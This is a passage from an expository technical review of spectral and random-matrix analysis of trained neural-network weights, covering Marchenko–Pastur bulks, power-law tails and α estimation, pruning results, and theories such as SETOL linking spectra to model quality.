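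Staats and colleagues also tested BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning on BoolQ left accuracy within the normal variation between runs, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works largely through the small singular values, and warn that compressing a model after alignment training could undo the alignment.

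The results aren't fully comparable. In the first case, the model could have repaired the damage during fine-tuning, so the result doesn't prove that the small singular values were unimportant beforehand. In Pythia, they mattered without any fine-tuning. The warning about alignment is plausible, but a test on yes-or-no questions is only indirect evidence for it.

### Why small values and random bulks can matter

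The difference between the image networks and the transformers comes partly from the shapes of their weight matrices. The second hidden layer of MLP512 was square, while the transformers' up- and down-projection matrices are rectangular. A square random matrix already has singular values close to zero, so training cannot push any of them noticeably below the bulk. In a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, even the smallest singular value starts at about half the typical size, so training can move singular values visibly below the bulk as well as above it.

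Shape is not the whole explanation, since some layers of the image networks were also far from square and their smallest singular vectors looked random. Thamm and colleagues note that a network can learn to classify images into a small number of classes through a few strong directions, and they leave open how far their result extends to other tasks. Their own rich network was an early sign that the result might not generalize, because its smallest singular vectors failed the Porter–Thomas test too.

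A direction with a small singular value can still matter, because its contribution to a layer's output is the singular value multiplied by the size of the input along that direction. If the inputs along one direction are typically 50 and the singular value is 0.1, the output is 5. A direction with a mid-sized singular value of 1 and inputs of about 1 contributes only 1. The overlap between singular vectors with small singular values and the inputs' main directions is consistent with this, though the overlap measure also counts directions along which the inputs hardly vary.

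Random directions can matter even when training never changed them. In an appendix to the transformer study, Staats and colleagues trained an image network whose first two layers stayed frozen at their random initial weights. It reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.5% for the same network with all layers trained. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until the sum of the values had fallen by 80%. The fully trained network still reached 50%, while the one with frozen layers fell to chance accuracy. Its later layers had learned to use the output of the random layers and depended on nearly all of it.

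### Cutting the bulk to compress a model

If the bulk were pure noise, removing it would make a model smaller without hurting its performance. A matrix with N rows and M columns has NM entries, and keeping only s singular values takes s(N + M) numbers, so this saves space only when s is below NM/(N + M). For the 4,000 by 1,000 layer from the previous section, that means keeping fewer than 800 of its 1,000 singular values.

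The results for small image networks are mixed. Nishikawa and colleagues applied their noise thresholds to every layer of LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and reached 76.4% accuracy with a reported compression of 69.2%. A competing method that learns how many values to keep reached 72.6% accuracy with 32.0% compression. But in a network trained on handwritten digits, removing the singular values inside the Marchenko–Pastur range lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling the error rate.

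Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, tested the idea on a larger scale with ViT-B/16, a transformer for images that scores 85.11% on ImageNet. They compared three ways of setting weights to zero, each followed by brief retraining. The simplest removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. The direct method removes or thins out the part of each matrix below the Marchenko–Pastur edge. The third uses the edge only to decide how many weights each layer should lose, after which it restores the entries that turn out to be most useful. (At low levels of pruning it simply removes the smallest weights.)

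| Weights removed | Smallest weights | Directly below the edge | Edge as a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84.46% | 84.55% | 84.64% |
| 50% | 81.67% | 82.57% | 83.37% |
| 70% | 67.44% | 71.53% | 78.01% |

The direct method beats the simplest one, so the edge does help identify what a network can do without. But the direct method still loses 2.5 percentage points at 50%, and Berlyand and colleagues call removing everything below the edge too coarse for modern image transformers. They do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise. The bulk also held 73% of the spectrum in one matrix and 99.73% in another from the same trained model.

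In language models, performance worsens gradually as compression increases. *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (2026) includes results for SVD-LLM, a method based on truncating singular values, on the attention matrices of Llama-2-13B. As the compression budget fell from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, perplexity rose at every step, from 5.31 to 5.68, 6.72 and 14.20. The best method in the comparison reached 7.52 at the tightest budget, so SVD-LLM's way of compressing accounts for much of the final increase.

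Theory suggests that the edge of the bulk may not separate signal from noise. The planted-signal model assumes a few strong directions, but *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (2025) studies signals spread over a fixed fraction of all directions. Such a signal changes the shape of the bulk and separates from it only when it is strong enough. Removing the bulk therefore also removes signals below that strength.

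### What a departure proves

A singular value outside the random baseline, or a singular vector that fails the Porter–Thomas test, is evidence that training changed the weights along that direction, but not evidence that the change was useful. This assumes that the baseline is right for the initialisation and that other causes, such as unequal neuron scales, have been ruled out.

Staats and colleagues trained a network on completely random labels, so it had no rule to learn. The singular vectors for its largest singular values still departed from the Porter–Thomas distribution, with p-values only somewhat higher than in the network trained on correct labels. With 40% of the labels shuffled, the p-values at the top of the spectrum barely changed. More departure also does not mean a better network, since the rich version of MLP512 had more large singular values than the typical version but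 lower test accuracy.

Some changes in the spectrum have little to do with the data. Many developers use weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights during training, which also changes the spectrum. Staats and colleagues attribute most of the change in Pythia's attention-output matrices to this kind of regularisation.

Testing whether a direction is useful requires removing it and measuring the effect on the model's performance. For a language model, public text is enough for this test. The result depends on which performance is measured. In the networks trained on partly shuffled labels, the intermediate singular values improved performance on the training set but hurt it on new images.

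## Power-law tails in trained weight matrices

A bulk of eigenvalues with a sharp edge and a few outliers describes many small or old networks well, but Martin and Mahoney mostly found a different pattern in large pretrained models. In AlexNet's dense layers, which connect every input to every neuron, no Marchenko–Pastur curve fitted the bulk. The eigenvalues thinned out gradually up to the largest one, with no edge that they could find.

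In a power-law tail, the density of eigenvalues is proportional to λ^(−α). If α is 2, the density falls to a quarter each time λ doubles, and if α is 3, it falls to an eighth. The same ratio holds throughout the tail, so no eigenvalue marks a boundary between noise and signal.

Martin and Mahoney fitted α to 24 layers of ImageNet classifiers and 82 layers of language models of the time, which did tasks such as reading comprehension. In more than 80% of these layers α was between 2 and 4, and in nearly all the rest it was below 6. They proposed that training produces these tails even without an explicit penalty on large weights, and that the tails mark well-trained layers. They call this heavy-tailed self-regularisation. The fitted exponents are evidence that the tails are common, but not that training produces them without a penalty or that they mark well-trained layers.

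### Six phases

Martin and Mahoney treat a trained weight matrix as noise plus signal and sort spectra by the strength of the signal relative to the noise, into five phases and a sixth, degenerate one. They produced the first five in a single layer of their small CIFAR-10 classifier, the 4,096 by 384 layer mentioned earlier, by changing only the batch size (the number of training examples used in each weight update).

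| Phase | What the spectrum shows | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur curve fits, and the largest eigenvalue sits at the edge | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | A small shelf of eigenvalues forms at or just above the edge | 100 |
| Bulk plus spikes | A clean bulk, with a few eigenvalues far above it | 32 |
| Bulk decay | The edge blurs, many eigenvalues lie above it, and the spikes move further out | Between 32 and 2 |
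| Heavy-tailed | There is no usable edge, and a tail replaces the bulk | 2 |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero | Not reached this way |

They track the progression with the MP soft rank, which is the upper edge of the fitted bulk divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is 1 for pure noise and falls as outliers grow. It is about 0.44 for the 512 by 512 layer described at the start, whose bulk ended at about 3.2 and whose largest eigenvalue was 7.2. In the heavy-tailed phase they set it to 0, since there is no edge to measure.

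In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) place LeNet5, a 1998 design for reading handwritten digits, in the third phase. They retrained it and plotted the eigenvalues for a layer of 2,450 by 500 weights. The bulk ended near 3.5, a few eigenvalues were scattered from there up to about 5, and the outliers reached almost 25. The network classified 99.25% of the test digits correctly. A network can therefore be excellent at its task without a heavy tail, and the phases can't be used to rank networks that do different tasks.

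The theory predicts rank collapse, and Martin and Mahoney induced it with an extreme penalty on the weights. They regard it as a sign of too much regularisation. Milder forms occur in ordinary models. Six of the 24 ImageNet layers had a smallest singular value close to zero, and the worst affected had lost about 15% of its spectrum. These six layers still had heavy tails. None of the 82 language layers had lost rank.

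### What the batch-size experiment shows

As the batches shrank, the largest eigenvalues grew, the soft rank and the stable rank both fell, and test accuracy generally improved. Martin and Mahoney conclude that small batches let training pick up finer correlations in the data, which produces both the tail and the better accuracy.

The experiment varied more than batch size, however. The learning rate was 0.01 for every batch size, and a network with batches of 2 makes 250 times as many updates in one pass through the data as one with batches of 500, so its weights have far more opportunity to move away from their starting values. Training accuracy also began to fall once batches were larger than about 100, so the networks with random-like spectra had fitted their training examples less well than the others. This is good evidence that the spectrum tracks how much training has changed a layer,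 but weaker evidence that, among networks trained equally long and equally well, the one with the heavier tail is better.

The phases are also hard to tell apart. Martin and Mahoney assigned them by inspecting histograms pooled over ten training runs, and a histogram from a single set of weights would be noisier. At a batch size of 2, the main mass of eigenvalues almost touched the outliers and its outline changed curvature, which they describe as consistent with the heavy-tailed phase. In the network's next layer, which has 384 by 192 weights, the same batch sizes produced only four of the five phases.

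### Fitting the exponent

To fit α, one first chooses a threshold λmin and treats the n eigenvalues above it as the tail. A power law that starts at λmin has the density

p(λ) = ((α − 1)/λmin) · (λ/λmin)^(−α)

Maximum likelihood picks the α under which the observed eigenvalues would have been most probable. One multiplies the densities of all the tail eigenvalues, takes the logarithm and sets its derivative with respect to α to zero. The solution is

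α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin)

where the sum runs over the tail. Suppose the tail eigenvalues are 8, 4 and 2 and the threshold is 1. The logarithms are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69, which add up to 4.16, so α = 1 + 3/4.16 = 1.72. If every weight grows by the same factor, so that the eigenvalues become 80, 40 and 20 and the threshold becomes 10, the ratios do not change and α is still 1.72.

Three eigenvalues are far too few for a reliable estimate of α. The usual standard error is (α − 1)/√n for n tail eigenvalues, which is 0.42 here and would be 0.09 with 500 tail eigenvalues and α = 3. This formula is only a rough guide because it assumes independent values, and eigenvalues are not independent.

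Martin and Mahoney choose the threshold λmin with a procedure that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman devised for power laws in general. They try each eigenvalue as λmin, fit α to everything above it, and keep the threshold that gives the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the fitted and observed tails. In the three-eigenvalue example the distance is 0.39, because the fitted curve puts 39% of the tail between 1 and 2, where there are no eigenvalues. For AlexNet's three dense layers, Martin and Mahoney report distances of 0.053, 0.037 and 0.019.

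WeightWatcher, the open-source program that grew out of this work, automates the procedure. For each weight matrix in a model, it computes the singular values, fits the tail, and lists α with the threshold and the distance. Averaging α over the layers gives one number for the model. The program can also repeat the analysis on shuffled matrices to look for correlation traps.

Many researchers who use α to adjust training or compress models use the Hill estimator instead. The formula is the same, but the user fixes the number of tail eigenvalues, k, and takes the next largest eigenvalue as the threshold. For example, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) always use the top half of the spectrum in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*. They acknowledge that more principled estimators exist but found this one more stable and easier to run on many models.

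### How the threshold and the matrix shape change α

For the eigenvalues 8, 4, 2 and 1, the estimated exponent is 1.72 with k = 3, as before, 1.96 with k = 2 and 2.44 with k = 1. In a long tail that follows a true power law, the estimate would settle as k varied, but in other spectra it may not.

The choice of threshold can change α substantially, even for pure noise. The Marchenko–Pastur curve has no power-law tail, but the formula still returns an α for it. For a large square matrix of independent noise, the top half of the eigenvalues gives α ≈ 2.1, while the top tenth gives about 6.5. The first value would suggest a well-trained layer and the second an untrained one. An α is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and WeightWatcher's values are not comparable with Hill estimates on half the spectrum.

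The fitted exponent also depends on the shape of the matrix. With the threshold always at the median, noise gives an exponent of about 2.1 for a square matrix, 3.5 for a 4,000 by 1,000 matrix and 3.8 for a 512 by 100 matrix. An elongated matrix has a narrower bulk, so its largest eigenvalues are closer to the median and the tail looks lighter.

Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, using untrained versions of ResNet-34 and VGG19. The Hill estimate of α was much higher for some layers than for others, even though none had been trained. Widening the networks also raised α for the final layer. In trained networks, the same bias can make a well-trained layer look poorly trained. The final layers of a ResNet-34 and a VGG16 trained to sort images into 100 classes, each with a 512 by 100 weight matrix, had a higher α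 than well-trained layers usually do.

To correct for this, they slide a window of fixed proportions over each matrix, compute the eigenvalues of every submatrix, pool them and fit α to the pooled set. Untrained layers then receive nearly identical values of α. But patterns that span the whole matrix become harder to detect, because a small window contains less of them. For example, the 4,000 by 1,000 layer with one planted pattern of squared strength 1 produced an outlier at 2.5. A 1,000 by 1,000 window contains a quarter of the pattern's energy. After normalisation the pattern's squared strength is still 1, but the detection threshold rises from one half to 1 for a square matrix, so the outlier disappears into the bulk.

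Aspect ratio does not explain most of the differences in α among the trained layers that Martin and Mahoney fitted. The first dense layers of the VGG networks are more than six times as long as they are wide and have a low α, between 2.0 and 2.4, while DenseNet-121's nearly square final layer has an α of 3.32. If aspect ratio were the main influence, the VGG layers would have the higher α. The bias matters most for layers with weak structure, where little else determines α, and for layers with only a hundred or so eigenvalues.

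### Which values count as normal

The range of 2 to 4 began as a description of published models, but it also matches a result about the random matrices with power-law entries described earlier. When the entries' exponent μ is below 4, the spectrum of a very large matrix has a tail with α = 1 + μ/2, so values of μ from 2 to 4 should give α from 2 to 3. In matrices of realistic size the measured α is often higher, and Martin and Mahoney estimate the relation between μ and α by simulation. On this basis, they class most of the layers as "moderately" heavy-tailed.

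Rules of thumb for α differ. Some guidelines give 2 to 4 as the healthy range and others allow 2 to 6, while in some later work on the theory, exactly 2 is ideal and anything below it is a sign of overfitting. The layers in the 2018 paper fit none of these rules neatly. Three versions of VGG that use batch normalisation, a common training aid, each have a layer with α just below 2 (1.95, 1.97 and 1.98). InceptionV3's two layers have α of 5.26 and 4.48, but their spectra have two humps, so a single tail describes them poorly. Martin and Mahoney call InceptionV3 extremely good and suggest that it might not be fully optimised.

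Papers also differ on whether a large α means a layer is undertrained or overtrained. Hu and colleagues follow the usual convention, in which undertrained layers have a larger α and well-trained or overtrained layers a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues write that layers with a larger α tend to be "over-trained" and layers with a smaller α "under-trained", although both papers use the same formula and Hu and Yang worked on both. The reversal is probably a wording mistake, since Zhang and colleagues use α to tell models apart and their method doesn't depend on which values indicate better training. An examiner who reads "overtrained" in a report based on α should still check which convention its writer used.

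### Are the tails really power laws?

Thamm and colleagues doubt that the tails are power laws. Their first test is a Hill plot, which shows the local exponent at each point in the tail. A power law would produce a long flat stretch. They found none in their 1,024-neuron network, their small convolutional network or AlexNet's second dense layer. In VGG19's third dense layer, a stretch of mid-sized eigenvalues corresponded to an α of about 2, but the slope steepened to about 3 among the largest eigenvalues.

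They also applied the statistical tests of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman to eight layers. The first checks whether a power law fits the eigenvalues. It generates 2,500 artificial samples from the fitted power law, fits a power law to each, and calculates the share whose fit is worse than that of the real eigenvalues. A share below 5% is evidence against the power law. The second test compares the power law with a truncated power law, which has an extra exponential factor and so falls faster for large eigenvalues.

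| Layer | α | p-value for a power law | Against a truncated power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024-neuron network, second layer | 2.51 | 0.002 | Truncated fits better |
| Small convolutional network, second convolutional layer | 2.14 | 0.96 | Inconclusive |
| AlexNet, first dense layer | 2.29 | 0.0004 | Inconclusive |
| AlexNet, second dense layer | 2.25 | 0.0004 | Inconclusive |
| AlexNet, third dense layer | 3.02 | 0.999 | Inconclusive |
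| VGG19, first dense layer | 2.27 | 0.001 | Inconclusive |
| VGG19, second dense layer | 2.19 | 0.0007 | Inconclusive |
| VGG19, third dense layer | 2.07 | 0.059 | Truncated fits better |

Thamm and colleagues reject the power law in six of the eight layers, five by the first test and VGG19's third dense layer by the second. Their comparison with a truncated power law was inconclusive in six of the eight layers.

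The two groups agree on the measurements, with values of α identical to two decimal places for all six AlexNet and VGG19 layers. Martin and Mahoney compared several candidate curves, including the exponential and the log-normal, and found that a power law or a truncated power law always fitted best. But the best of several candidates can still fit badly, which is what the p-values in the table measure.

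Sample size weakens both results. With thousands of eigenvalues, the test detects departures too small to matter in practice. AlexNet's second dense layer, with 4,096 eigenvalues, fails even though its fitted curve stays within 4 percentage points of the observed one. The third dense layer passes partly because it fits more closely and partly because it has only 1,000 eigenvalues, which makes a misfit harder to detect. The artificial samples consist of independent values, whereas repulsion between eigenvalues usually keeps them closer to their theoretical curve. This makes the test too lenient, if anything, so the rejections probably stand.

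The tails are also short. The largest eigenvalues of the two InceptionV3 layers are about 23 and 30, so a tail that starts at 1 or 2 covers little more than a factor of ten. Over such a range, a power law, a truncated power law and several other curves can look nearly the same, which is why comparing them often doesn't identify a best fit.

### α as a summary of shape

Thamm and colleagues conclude that a fitted α is a heuristic for telling spectra apart, not a property of the tail. They accept that the spectra are heavy-tailed in the loose sense of having more large eigenvalues than noise would produce, but they do not accept that a single exponent describes them.

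If they are right, α can't be used to infer a class of random matrices, because the formula α = 1 + μ/2 applies only to power laws. The value 2 then loses its theoretical justification as a boundary. It could still be a useful boundary, but only if networks on either side of it behave differently.

Even as a summary, α barely reflects the largest eigenvalues, which were the most informative part of the spectrum in earlier tests. Each tail eigenvalue contributes one logarithm to the sum used to estimate α, so the few largest have little influence. With 500 tail eigenvalues and α = 3, the logarithms add up to 250. Doubling the largest eigenvalue adds 0.69 to this sum and lowers α to 2.994. If that eigenvalue holds only a small share of the total, the same change cuts the stable rank almost in half. Two layers can therefore have the same α and very different outliers, so the outliers have to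 be counted separately.

α is still a convenient summary because it reduces thousands of eigenvalues to one number that can be followed during training. Analysts can compare two layers of the same shape, or two checkpoints of the same layer, if they use the same fitting procedure for both. For a single layer, the natural reference is the α of its shuffled copies, with the tail defined in the same way. If a trained square layer has an α of 2.2 on the top half of its spectrum and its shuffled copies have an α of 2.1, the 2.2 is little evidence that the layer is healthy.

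## Explanations of heavy tails and their link to quality

Martin and Mahoney's theory raises the questions of why training produces heavy tails and why a network with a certain tail should be more accurate than one without it. Answering one may not answer the other, because a process can produce a heavy tail whether or not the network learns anything useful.

### Noise that multiplies the weights

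Developers usually compute each update from a small random batch of examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Take a model with a single weight w and the loss ½(wx − y)². With learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, an update on the example (x, y) changes w to

(1 − ηx²) · w + ηxy

The random example both shifts the weight and multiplies it. Suppose η is 0.5, and x² is 1 in four fifths of the examples and 6 in the rest. The distance between w and its best value then halves at most updates but doubles at one in five. Label errors keep it from shrinking to zero. The distance becomes large only when doublings outnumber halvings, and each extra doubling is four times less likely than the last. The chance of exceeding a given size therefore falls to a quarter whenever that size doubles, which is a power law.

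This example had no heavy-tailed inputs, since x² took only two values. Similarly, *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) measured gradient noise in real networks and found much lighter tails than a power law, which is compatible with heavy tails in the weights that SGD eventually produces.

Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, applied this mechanism to SGD in general. Their results agree with the observation that smaller batches go with heavier tails, but the results concern the values individual weights take over time. They left a proof for the spectrum to future work.

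Heavy-tailed entries alone would give the spectrum a heavy tail, as in the random matrices that Martin and Mahoney used as models. The spectrum of one of these, with μ = 2.5, resembles that of AlexNet's third dense layer on a log-log histogram. But *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) reports that the eigenvalues of modern weight matrices are heavy-tailed while their entries are not. It adds that the multiplicative mechanism, as studied so far, seems to appear mainly when training is chaotic. The shuffling control can test whether a given layer's heavy tail comes from its entries.

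*From SGD to Spectra* (2025) treats SGD as a continuous random process with equally strong noise in every direction, and predicts how each singular value changes. For eight singular values, the predictions closely matched simulations up to the heavy-tailed range, then deviated. The paper attributes this to real noise being stronger along the largest singular vectors, which would mean that the equal-noise assumption fails where the tail begins.

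### Spikes that spread into the bulk

Heavy tails can also form without gradient noise. In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a "student" network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden neurons to imitate a "teacher" function that depends on a single direction of its input. They trained only the first layer, using all 2,000 training examples in every update, then fitted the last layer to fresh data with a standard regression formula.

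The first gradient in this setting is close to a rank-one matrix, so a large enough first step adds a planted pattern to the random initial weights and produces an outlier. This took a learning rate of about 2,000 with plain gradient descent, but 0.1 was enough with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

The earlier detection threshold roughly explains the figure for Adam. Adam's first step moves every weight up or down by about the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. In a 1,500 by 1,000 matrix with unit noise, a rank-one pattern with entries of ±η becomes detectable when η exceeds about 0.03. Kothapalli and colleagues found an outlier at η = 0.1 and none at η = 0.01.

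With further updates, the outlier spread into the bulk. At a learning rate of 0.2, the spike appeared after one step, the bulk began to decay by step 5, and a heavy tail was forming by step 50. These stages match three of Martin and Mahoney's phases. A heavy tail formed after 10 steps at a learning rate of 1, but took 10,000 steps at 0.1 and about a million at 0.01.

Heavy tails also appeared in two standard image networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, after only ten full-batch Adam steps, so a heavy tail does not prove that training is well advanced. The final exponent α also cannot be used to determine how quickly the tail formed. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) points out that runs whose tails appear at step 5 and step 190 may end with similar estimates of α. Distinguishing such runs requires checkpoints saved during training.

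The tail tracked accuracy in part of the student–teacher experiment. After ten Adam steps on 8,000 examples, learning rates from 0.01 to 1 gave Hill estimates of α between 2 and 2.5, and within that range a lower α went with a lower test error. Between learning rates of 1 and 100, the Hill estimate hardly changed even though the spectra differed, because the spike strongly influenced the estimate. Learning rates above 100 gave an α below 1.8 but did not lower the test error further.

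An α between 2 and 2.5 is not very distinctive, because an untrained 1,500 by 1,000 matrix already has an α of about 2.45 when the Hill estimate uses the top half of the spectrum, as is common. The fall in α from that starting point is the informative part of the result, but it cannot be measured from the final weights alone.

*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) suggests why heavy tails and accuracy might go together. Depending on how the networks were trained, their spectra stayed unchanged, gained one spike or developed a heavy tail, and the heavy-tailed networks generalised best. The top 100 eigenvectors of a heavy-tailed network had aligned with the directions that determined the target. In one case the target depended on five directions, and the trained spectrum had five leading outliers above a heavy-tailed bulk.

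However, *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) describes spikes that form in directions unrelated to the teacher and carry no information about the target. They arise from the interaction between SGD updates, the second layer's weights and the signal the network has already learned. Both kinds of spike appear as outliers, so seeing an outlier in the weights is not enough to tell them apart.

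A full theory of these spikes has to account for their dependence on the initial weights, which the planted-signal formulas ignore. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) writes the trained matrix as the initial noise plus one rank-one term per update, where each term depends on the noise. It derives equations for the resulting spectrum in very wide networks.

### Weaker repulsion between eigenvalues

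Hodgkinson and colleagues look for a random matrix model with a heavy-tailed spectrum but ordinary entries. They also consider whether the tails come from the data, since correlations in large datasets often follow power laws. They accept that the data matter. However, they argue that if the data alone explained the tails, different architectures trained on the same data should have similar exponents, and the exponents are not similar.

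Their alternative starts from the repulsion between eigenvalues. For an ordinary random matrix, the probability of a set of eigenvalues includes a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for each pair, so two eigenvalues 0.01 apart are 100 times less likely, by this factor alone, than two that are 1 apart. The High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur model raises each factor to the power κ/N, where N is the number of eigenvalues. With κ = 2 and N = 1,000, the same two eigenvalues are only about 1% less likely. ("High temperature" is a physicist's term for weak repulsion.)

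As κ grows, the model approaches the Marchenko–Pastur curve. As κ shrinks, the eigenvalues behave more like independent draws, and the sharp edge becomes a gradual tail. Hodgkinson and colleagues identify three influences that lower κ or otherwise make the tail heavier: complex correlations in the data, a lower "temperature" during training, and less random eigenvectors.

Hodgkinson and colleagues link their model to training through a simplified picture of an optimiser. They assume that it balances a low average loss against staying close to the initial distribution of weights, with a temperature setting the balance. This temperature is separate from the one in the model's name. From this assumption they derive a probability density for the features, the internal values that a network computes from its inputs. They then propose one general form of density for several kinds of trained matrix.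 They call it an ansatz, a reasoned assumption to be judged by its consequences.

The model predicts a truncated power law for weight matrices, which agrees with earlier evidence that this curve fitted better than a pure power law in two of Thamm and colleagues' eight layers. But a tail with an exponential cut-off is heavy only in comparison with the Marchenko–Pastur edge, because its density eventually falls about as fast as an exponential. The fitted α also depends on how close the threshold is to the cut-off.

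The model also implies that repulsion between neighbouring eigenvalues is weak for small κ, which would make very small gaps common. Thamm and colleagues, however, found ordinary repulsion in all 22 trained layers they tested. The model may therefore describe the overall shape of a spectrum correctly but not the repulsion between its eigenvalues.

### SETOL and the exponent 2

*SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025), short for Semi-Empirical Theory of Learning, addresses why the tail should predict accuracy. In nuclear physics and quantum chemistry, a semi-empirical theory derives the form of an equation and takes some of its quantities from measurement. In SETOL, the measured quantity is the spectrum of a trained layer.

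The central quantity, layer quality, estimates how much one layer contributes to correct answers on new examples. Its derivation starts from a student–teacher model in which the student's error depends on how much its weights overlap with the teacher's. Martin and Hinrichs extend the model from weight vectors to weight matrices and average the squared overlap over random matrices. For very large layers, the formula for this average involves the R-transform, a function that encodes the shape of a spectrum.

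That reduction is the derived part, and it depends on several assumptions. Martin and Hinrichs treat each layer as its own student–teacher problem and use two standard approximations from statistical physics, the annealed and the high-temperature approximation. They add two simplifying assumptions of their own, one of which is the ERG condition. It is named after the exact renormalisation group, a physics method that averages out the weakly correlated parts of a system to leave a simpler description of the rest. To obtain explicit formulas, they must also choose a mathematical model of the spectrum, and they list several candidates.

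Martin and Hinrichs write that α = 2 "appears to be a critical exponent", a number that characterises a physical system at a phase transition. They associate it empirically with ideal learning and argue that it marks the boundary between generalisation and overfitting, but no theorem establishes this. One of their candidate spectra has an α of exactly 2, which shows that the value is possible, not that it is necessary. The claim also depends on a reliable estimate of α, which the power-law tests by Thamm and colleagues put in doubt.

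On a small three-layer network, Martin and Hinrichs report excellent agreement with their main assumptions. In large published models, α and a metric based on the ERG condition led to similar assessments of layers. This similarity provides only limited support, because both metrics come from the same eigenvalues and could agree without either predicting accuracy.

### A quality score from the last layer

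Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, start from a standard statistical measure of quality, the Bayes free energy, instead of from the tail. They divide a network into its last weight matrix W and everything before it, which turns each input into a list of features. The marginal likelihood is the average probability that randomly drawn last layers give to the training labels when the features are held fixed. It is high if many different last layers predict the labels well from those features. The Bayes free energy is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so a lower value is better.

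Computing it would normally require the training data, but under one strong assumption the last layer is enough. Take a network with one feature, one output and one training example. If the label is 1 and the feature is 2, the weight that fits exactly is 0.5. Anyone who knows the label and the weight can work backwards to the feature. Wilson and colleagues do the same with matrices. They assume that the network reproduces its training labels exactly (interpolation), and that W is the smallest matrix that does so. The features then follow from W and the labels, and what remains of the labels is a term that is the same for every model trained on the same dataset. Dropping it gives

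F = (r/2m) · Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) · ln det(WᵀW) + ½ · ln(2π/r)

Here m is the number of outputs, the trace Tr(WᵀW) is the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and ln det(WᵀW) is the sum of their logarithms. The randomly drawn last layers have smaller weights when the regulariser r, which Wilson and colleagues write as λ, is larger.

The value of r that minimises F is one divided by the mean eigenvalue. With that choice, the formula becomes

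F = (1 + ln 2π)/2 + ½ · ln(arithmetic mean / geometric mean)

where both means are over the eigenvalues. The constant is about 1.419. The rest, the excess, is zero when all eigenvalues are equal and positive otherwise.

| Eigenvalues | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 1, 1, 0.25 | 1.5625 | 1 | 0.223 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.01 | 0.7525 | 0.316 | 0.433 |

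At the best r, the score is a shape metric, because multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number changes both means by the same factor. Unlike α, it responds strongly to small eigenvalues. In the last row, a single weak direction raises the excess to almost twice that of the row above, though a fit to the largest eigenvalues would be unaffected by it.

The derivation makes the demanding assumptions that the task is squared-error regression and that the features vary in no more directions than there are outputs. With 2,000 features and 1,000 classes, the features could vary in at most half of the possible directions. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers with more weights than they need come close to this limit after long training.

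Language models break the assumptions in other ways. They do not reproduce their training text exactly, and they usually have more outputs (one for each word or word fragment) than features. A variant of the formula handles the case of more outputs than features by using WWᵀ in place of WᵀW, but the theory does not allow comparisons between models with different numbers of features. Wilson and colleagues make such comparisons anyway and call the results surprisingly good. The score's results on language models are therefore empirical and do not confirm the theory.

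### Why the best score belongs to an even spectrum

A score that rewards equal eigenvalues seems to contradict a theory in which heavy tails indicate good models. To examine this, Wilson and colleagues calculate the score for spectra that follow the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur model, which has two parameters, κ and β. They call the ratio κ/β the heaviness. For a fixed κ, one heaviness gives the best score, and once a network reaches it, the score improves as κ increases.

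The word "heaviness" is misleading here. If the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the ratio κ/β is proportional to the mean eigenvalue, so it measures the size of the weights more than the shape of the tail. The effect of κ follows from their formulas for the mean and the second moment, which give

variance / mean² = γ + 2γ/κ

where γ is M/N. With γ = 1/4, this relative variance is 0.75 for κ = 1 and 0.30 for κ = 10, and it approaches 0.25, the Marchenko–Pastur value, as κ grows. Raising κ at the best ratio therefore makes the spectrum more even. Increasing κ while β stays fixed does push the tail outwards, which is the sense in which Wilson and colleagues describe a larger κ as heavier. Hodgkinson and colleagues, by contrast, associate heavier tails with a smaller κ.

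The Marchenko–Pastur curve, which is the spectrum of an untrained layer, has the lowest possible score within the model. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this and resolve it by assuming interpolation. The score then applies only to weights that fit the training set, and random weights generally do not fit a complex one. Among weights that do fit, those whose spectrum is closest to Marchenko–Pastur score lowest. On this reading, a heavy tail is a side effect of fitting difficult data, and if two networks fit equally well, the one whose spectrum is closer to that of random weights should be better.

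This reconciliation limits what an examiner can conclude from the weights alone. In an experiment with shuffled training labels, the score's absolute level did not distinguish untrained networks from trained ones, so the examiner would first have to establish by other means that the network had fitted its training set. The reconciliation supports, at most, a preference for just enough structure to fit the data, not the rule that a smaller α is better.

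### How well the score ranks models

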